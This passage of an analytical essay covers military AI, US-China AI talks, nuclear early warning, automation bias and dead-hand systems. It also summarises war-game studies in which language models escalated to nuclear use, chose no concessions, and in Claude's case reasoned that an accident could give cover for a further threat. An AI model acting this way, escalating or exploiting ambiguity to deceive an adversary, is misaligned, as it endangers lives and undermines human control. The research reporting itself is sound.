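Submarine warfare in the First World War shows how such a rule collapses. Prize law required an attacker to provide for the safety of a merchant ship's crew before sinking it. To do this, a submarine had to surface, where a single gun could sink it, and Britain armed merchant ships and sent out decoys with hidden guns. Surfacing also gave up surprise, the submarine's main advantage. Germany turned to sinking ships without warning, even though this eventually helped bring the United States into the war. Attempts to regulate submarines had failed to adapt the existing rules to them.

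A shoot-second rule may be easier to apply to machines than to people, because waiting for the enemy's first shot risks only equipment when a vessel has no crew. This advantage disappears if the vessel is guarding a crewed ship, because the first shot may then kill people.

The rule can also fail when neither side wants to break it. Suppose the vessel's sensors mistake a flare from the cutter for gunfire. The vessel fires back, as the rule permits, and the rival's escort, which really has come under fire, does the same. States would also have to agree on what counts as an attack, because the rival could jam the vessel, ram it or tow it away without firing a shot. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it five days later.

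### Markings and off-limits areas

States could mark their autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts that show how much the machine decides for itself. Pilots already do something similar when they tip a wing to show an opponent the missiles underneath. The opponent can see the missiles, but can't confirm from a light that software is controlling a vessel. A navy could leave the light off, or use it to make a deliberate probe look like a machine's error. A truthful marking could also put a system at risk. If the vessel at the shoal showed that it was out of contact, the rival would know that it could seize the vessel without an immediate reaction from its owner.

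Degrees of autonomy are also hard to express in a few signals, since many systems switch between modes. Operators have caused accidents by misunderstanding their own automated systems, and a foreign crew would know less about them. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal others trust but misread can be at least as dangerous as no signal. A marking that commits the system to one visible behavior, such as keeping a mile away, would be easier to understand and check than one that gives a level of autonomy.

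States could instead keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as a demilitarized zone, an airliner route or waters that several countries claim. This would have prevented the incident at the shoal. But a ban would help most in the places where governments have the most to lose by appearing to give up a claim. It is most promising where both sides already acknowledge the dispute and have procedures for keeping their forces apart. A ban might also have to cover every uncrewed vessel, because an observer cannot easily tell an autonomous boat from a remotely controlled one.

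### Military and academic talks

Rival militaries could settle many of these details in private. Officers from one navy could ask how the other's vessel reacts to a lost communications link or a warning shot, and get an answer without pressure on either government to look tough in public. Such talks are hardest to hold when tensions are high, which is also when countries need them most. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China canceled several military dialogues with the United States, including the meetings under the 1998 agreement. The two militaries did not resume those meetings until 2024.

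Unofficial Track II dialogues are easier to continue because they do not commit governments to anything. That also limits what they can achieve, though participants may later enter government and bring what they learned. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, describes discussions on topics from defining terms to confidence-building measures, and its author reports that many experts on both sides have similar concerns.

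The experts differ on where officials should begin. Another Tsinghua CISS text recommends starting with misuse by non-state actors, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. A commentary by CNAS (2026) calls military AI the most tractable subject because both governments want to avoid unintended escalation. The American suggestion is more useful for addressing the danger at the shoal, but the Chinese one would require less of two militaries that distrust each other.

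### The US-China channel of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House used "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American preparations. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first talks took place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations.

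It is unclear whether the channel covers military systems, because the published wording refers only to AI "incidents". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) describes the original American proposal as a mechanism for reporting AI-related national security incidents, which could include a runaway drone. Bessent later spoke of serious incidents involving either side's models, which sounds more like a failure at an AI company. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report or what should follow an alert. The researcher Christopher LaRoche has argued that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

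Lonergan considers the arrangement a confidence-building measure rather than arms control. It is voluntary, has no enforcement or verification mechanism, and would neither slow AI development nor change the balance of power. These limits also make it easy to accept. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump agreed to it while saying he was reluctant to add guardrails.

The governments had promised another exchange in November, and Bessent expected it to cover the testing of advanced models and human control over them. By November 17 they had not announced a separate date for it. Trump and Xi discussed AI, among other subjects, when they met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). It is not publicly clear whether the governments also held the promised exchange.

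Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Even if both governments kept to Bessent's version, it would not cover the vessel at the shoal, because following a coast guard cutter is not a major operation.

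Another result of the September summit may be more relevant. China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis prevention and crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The ministry gave few details, but rules for uncrewed vessels would fit better in that memorandum than in a channel that grew out of trade talks.

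## AI in early warning, command advice and nuclear weapons

The CNAS report advises caution about using AI for early warning and for forecasting what an adversary will do, because leaders may act on incorrect output. An error in assessing a missile warning could help to start a nuclear war even if the software controls no weapon, while an autonomous boat's error in an encounter may start a border incident.

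Nuclear powers have automated much of their early warning for decades, using satellites and radars to detect launches and computers to alert the officers on duty. Machine learning might recognize a launch sooner and more accurately. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, note that this would make the system less likely to miss a real attack, so a surprise attack would be less likely to succeed. Horowitz adds that faster detection could give leaders more time to think and less reason to act hastily on a false warning.

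Early-warning software has no real attacks to learn from, and test launches provide data only on what a single missile looks like. Forecasting an attack is harder still. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that there are no data on which signs reliably come before a pre-emptive nuclear strike. A country preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to retaliate because it fears a strike. Software could flag unusual activity, but it would have little basis for determining what it means.

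### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose software checks the sensors once a minute and wrongly reports an attack once in 10,000 checks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the software would give about 53 false alarms a year, or about one a week. Suppose also that a real attack happens once a century and the software always detects it. The table shows how likely an alarm is to be real at this error rate and two lower ones. All the figures are invented.

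| False alarms per check | How often a false alarm occurs | Chance that a given alarm is real |
|---|---|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | About once a week | 0.02% |
| 1 in 1 million | About once in two years | 2% |
| 1 in 100 million | About once in 190 years | 66% |

An alarm from software that is right 99.99% of the time would therefore be almost useless as a reason to launch. Engineers would also find it very hard to prove that a system had reached the accuracy in the bottom row. They would need about 300 million checks without a false alarm to be 95% confident of it, which would take nearly 600 years at one check a minute. They could run simulated checks much faster, but the result would depend on how realistic the simulation was.

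A second sensor can make false alarms much rarer. If a satellite and a radar each give a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, and their errors are independent, both will give one on the same check only once in 100 million. But two programs trained on the same simulated attacks may make the same mistake at the same moment.

### The false alarm of 1983

In September 1983 the Soviet Union's Oko satellite system indicated that five American intercontinental missiles were on their way. A siren sounded, and a red screen flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike". Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on watch, had to tell his superiors what was happening. The computer warning was rated at the highest level of confidence, but Petrov thought the chance of a real attack was about even. He had a "funny feeling", and he doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles.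 He correctly reported a malfunction. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

Oko did not use machine learning, so the case is evidence about automated warning in general. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and nobody knows what the Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack. But he used knowledge the computer lacked about how a government would probably begin a nuclear war.

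The satellites had measured a flash of light, and the computer presented this as a missile strike. Horowitz and colleagues argue that if the screen had shown "flash", the officer would have had to decide what had caused it. That takes longer, which is a serious drawback when a missile may arrive within half an hour, but it makes officers less likely to accept the machine's interpretation without noticing that it is one.

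### Automation bias

Other operators have been less skeptical than Petrov. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own better judgement or other evidence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases, the operators made the final decision to fire but relied on incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. Army investigators found that Patriot crews at the time had a culture of "trusting the system without question". Crews now train on similar scenarios.

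The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found the same tendency in flight-simulation experiments in 1999. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than participants without one. They missed events that the aid failed to flag. They also followed its wrong advice when their training and other, fully accurate instruments contradicted it.

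In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how automation bias depends on what people know about AI. About 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, so the effect may be larger or smaller among trained officers. If it holds for them, a brief introduction to AI could make officers too trusting, and only more thorough training would correct this.

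During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and AI's role in it is still disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, whose Maven system helped American forces select targets, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by November 26. Outdated intelligence could have misled planners without any AI, so Minab is not yet an established example of automation bias.

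### Software that advises leaders

Software can also mislead leaders if their own fears have shaped its data. During the Cold War the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed a program called VRYAN to compare Soviet and American strength. It was meant to warn leaders when only a pre-emptive nuclear strike could stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to report information that fitted their leaders' suspicions, which the program's results then appeared to confirm. Horowitz and colleagues believe that this added to the Soviet alarm of 1983, when Moscow reportedly put forces on higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer.

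Language models could now give such advice in words, with reasons. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models of the time tended to escalate simple simulated conflicts. That year, Lamparth and colleagues also found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer simulation at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two opposing fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models generated a stated intention and then an action, which could differ from it. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

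In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield rather than destroying a country. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step, and a simulated accident turned it into all-out war.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most with the circumstances. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A safety test that covered only crises without deadlines would have made it look restrained.

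Payne's rules gave each nuclear action a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more severe by accident, and only the side responsible knew that the escalation was accidental. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, but that figure mostly reflects the rules. At 10% per action, ten nuclear actions have a 65% chance of producing at least one accident. The models' reasoning after accidents is more informative. In several games Claude noted that its opponent might mistake an accident for part of a deliberate strategy, and that this could provide cover for a further threat. A hotline for reporting accidents is useful only if the side responsible chooses to admit them.

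The results are weak evidence of how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis, because the rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Human players might also have used nuclear weapons under those rules, but the study included none for comparison. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and newer models have since replaced the three he tested. The study does show that these models' safety training did not stop them from choosing nuclear weapons, and that their behavior could change sharply when a crisis had a deadline, as real crises often do. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. However, an official who asks one for advice during a crisis could still be influenced by it.

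### Human control over launch decisions

Horowitz and Scharre examine two measures for nuclear weapons. One is an agreement among nuclear powers that humans will control every launch decision. It would rule out any automatic trigger, so a malfunction alone could not launch a weapon. It could also give established nuclear powers a reason to discuss launch procedures with newer ones. But the Patriot operators also had the final decision and still fired on friendly aircraft. An agreement that only requires a human to approve a launch would not stop a person who believes a false warning from approving one.

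The strongest objection comes from states that fear *decapitation*, an attack that kills their leaders before they can order retaliation. Such a state may want a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automatic one called Perimeter. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service, but Horowitz and colleagues describe the basic sequence:

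1. Officers switched the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for the light, radiation, shock and pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff, the military high command.
4. If no order to stop arrived within a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour, authority to launch passed to duty officers in a bunker.
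5. Those officers could then fire rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missile silos.

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which seems odd for a deterrent. Former Soviet officers explained that its purpose was to calm their own leaders. A leader who is sure of retaliation can wait out an ambiguous warning, whereas one who expects to lose their missiles may feel compelled to use them first. Banning dead-hand systems such as Perimeter could therefore make a hasty launch more likely. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made a similar case for the United States in 2019, arguing that it might need an automated response based on AI.

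Perimeter also shows why the wording of an agreement matters. It left the last step to humans, so it might satisfy a rule that a person must make the final decision, but it would not satisfy one requiring the country's leaders to authorize every launch.

Horowitz and Scharre say that if a state signed the agreement and then cheated, the other signatories would lose little. Most states would sign only if the agreement matched what they already did. The United States wants human control for its own reasons, and would not need to build a dead hand just because a rival had one. This is a good argument that signing is safe, but it also implies that the agreement would change few states' behavior. A rival's secret dead hand could still malfunction and start a war, and the agreement might lead other governments to stop looking for it.

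### Uncrewed launch platforms

The other measure would ban uncrewed submarines, bombers and other recoverable vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. It would not affect missiles, bombs and torpedoes, which are already uncrewed but make only one trip. A crew on board can physically stop a launch if the software fails or someone hacks the communications link. Without a crew, a malfunction could also leave nuclear weapons in foreign hands. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone carrying no nuclear weapons came down in Iran, which gained its technology.

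Endurance is the main reason to build uncrewed vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. Crews have flown the American B-2 bomber for at most about 40 hours at a time, while an uncrewed aircraft had flown for 80 by 2019. A country with few nuclear weapons might feel safer if some could stay in the air or at sea for long periods, out of reach of a first strike. In 2012 a Russian air force general said that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. The American air force designed its B-21 bomber to be able to fly without a crew, but the general in charge of its bombers said in 2016 that he wanted people on board, particularly for nuclear missions.

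In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre knew of no country that had deployed an uncrewed nuclear platform. Governments usually find it easier to give up a weapon they do not have, and they could reverse the decision if they later judged such platforms necessary and safe.

The proposed ban would not cover Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed underwater drone, because it does not return and would therefore count as a torpedo. President Vladimir Putin announced Poseidon in 2018 as a response to American missile defenses, and said in October 2025 that Russia had tested one successfully. Horowitz notes that in theory it could wait for years near an enemy's coast. Russia might then lose contact with it while it was armed and close to its target, which is also the danger with an uncrewed submarine. Even a direct trip to New York would take more than a day and a half at its reported top speed,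 and the two governments might agree to a ceasefire in that time. A ban on uncrewed nuclear weapons that can patrol would cover this danger better than a ban on those that can return.

### What governments have promised

Governments have done more about human control than about uncrewed platforms, but only informally. In 2022 France, Britain and the United States submitted a joint paper to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They said they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends this commitment to the warnings and advice behind a launch order, but the paper does not say how thoroughly a human must check them.

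In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China arguably conceded more than the United States. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Chinese officials have worried more about missing a real attack than about false alarms, because they doubt that their warning systems would detect a sudden American strike. As Bessent described it, the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 would extend human involvement to all major military operations.

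A larger group of countries has tried to go further at the United Nations. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, which urged nuclear powers to maintain human control. The United States and Russia voted against it, although the United States supports the principle of human control.

Perry World House, the research center that Horowitz directs, observed in 2026 that governments have found it fairly easy to say they won't let an algorithm launch nuclear weapons, but have made no formal commitments. The treaty system that could hold such commitments has also weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and the NPT review conference that year ended without an agreed document. Perry World House thinks concern about AI could revive cooperation on nuclear risks.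 It argues that an agreement made now would not be out of date within months, because militaries absorb new technology slowly.

### Trust in AI and confidence in retaliation

Horowitz returned to these questions in 2026 and described how the danger may change over three stages, which differ in how well users think a technology works compared with how well it actually works. In the first, enthusiasm makes people overconfident, so automation bias is most likely and a military may trust warning software that is not ready. Accidents and disappointments then create a *trust gap*, in which people rely on the technology less than they should. For example, an officer might ignore software that had correctly identified a false alarm. In the last stage, *calibration*, people learn from experience to trust the technology as much as its performance justifies.

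Horowitz calls the model notional and acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet on AI in nuclear forces. Countries, or even units of one army, could be at different stages at the same time, and a serious accident could set adoption back. A small trust gap might be useful in early warning, because an officer who slightly underrates the software will look harder for errors.

How much risk a state accepts will also depend on its *second-strike capability*, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being struck first. A simple calculation shows why. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is real, *W* the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake, and *L* the additional harm from waiting if the attack is real, mainly the loss of the means to retaliate. Launching at once looks better than waiting only if *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, or

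*p* > *W* / (*W* + *L*).

Suppose *W* is 100. If a first strike would destroy most of the state's missiles, *L* might also be 100, and its leaders would launch if they thought the warning more than 50% likely to be real. If the missiles are safe in submarines, *L* might be only 5, and leaders would launch only if they were more than about 95% sure. An alarm from the best software in the table above, with a 66% chance of being real, would lead the vulnerable state to launch and the secure state to wait. No government decides by formula, but leaders whose missiles are vulnerable do have an incentive to launch on less certain warnings.

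Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green made the second-strike argument in 2019. The 2021 report used it mainly as an objection to banning dead hands, but it is central to the 2026 article. Horowitz expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation than the United States, and says autocratic leaders may want it because they distrust their own soldiers. France, Britain, the United States and China have disavowed AI control of nuclear decisions, but Horowitz does not list North Korea, Pakistan or Russia among the states that have. The states whose automation would be most dangerous are therefore the least likely to adopt the 2021 measure.

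The argument also makes policies unrelated to AI more important. If a country expands its missile defenses, as the United States plans to with "Golden Dome", its rivals may doubt that their retaliation would get through and turn to riskier automation. A larger or better-hidden arsenal could make a country more confident in its ability to retaliate and less likely to turn to such automation, but a larger one would conflict with the goal of reducing nuclear weapons.

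AI could weaken a country's confidence in its ability to retaliate if it helped an enemy find submarines and mobile missile launchers. Horowitz doubts that this will be easy. A launcher can move after a drone sees it and before a missile arrives, and small underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly. However, a government may automate its forces because it fears they could be tracked, even if its rivals cannot track them.

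The model's last stage, calibration, is its weakest when applied to early warning because it requires experience. Pilots or Patriot crews can learn from exercises and past accidents. Warning officers can learn how often their software gives false alarms, but not how it performs in a real nuclear attack, because they will never have a series of attacks to learn from. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that, for this reason, years of good performance in peacetime could give leaders unjustified confidence. More experience with AI could therefore make overconfidence in early warning worse.
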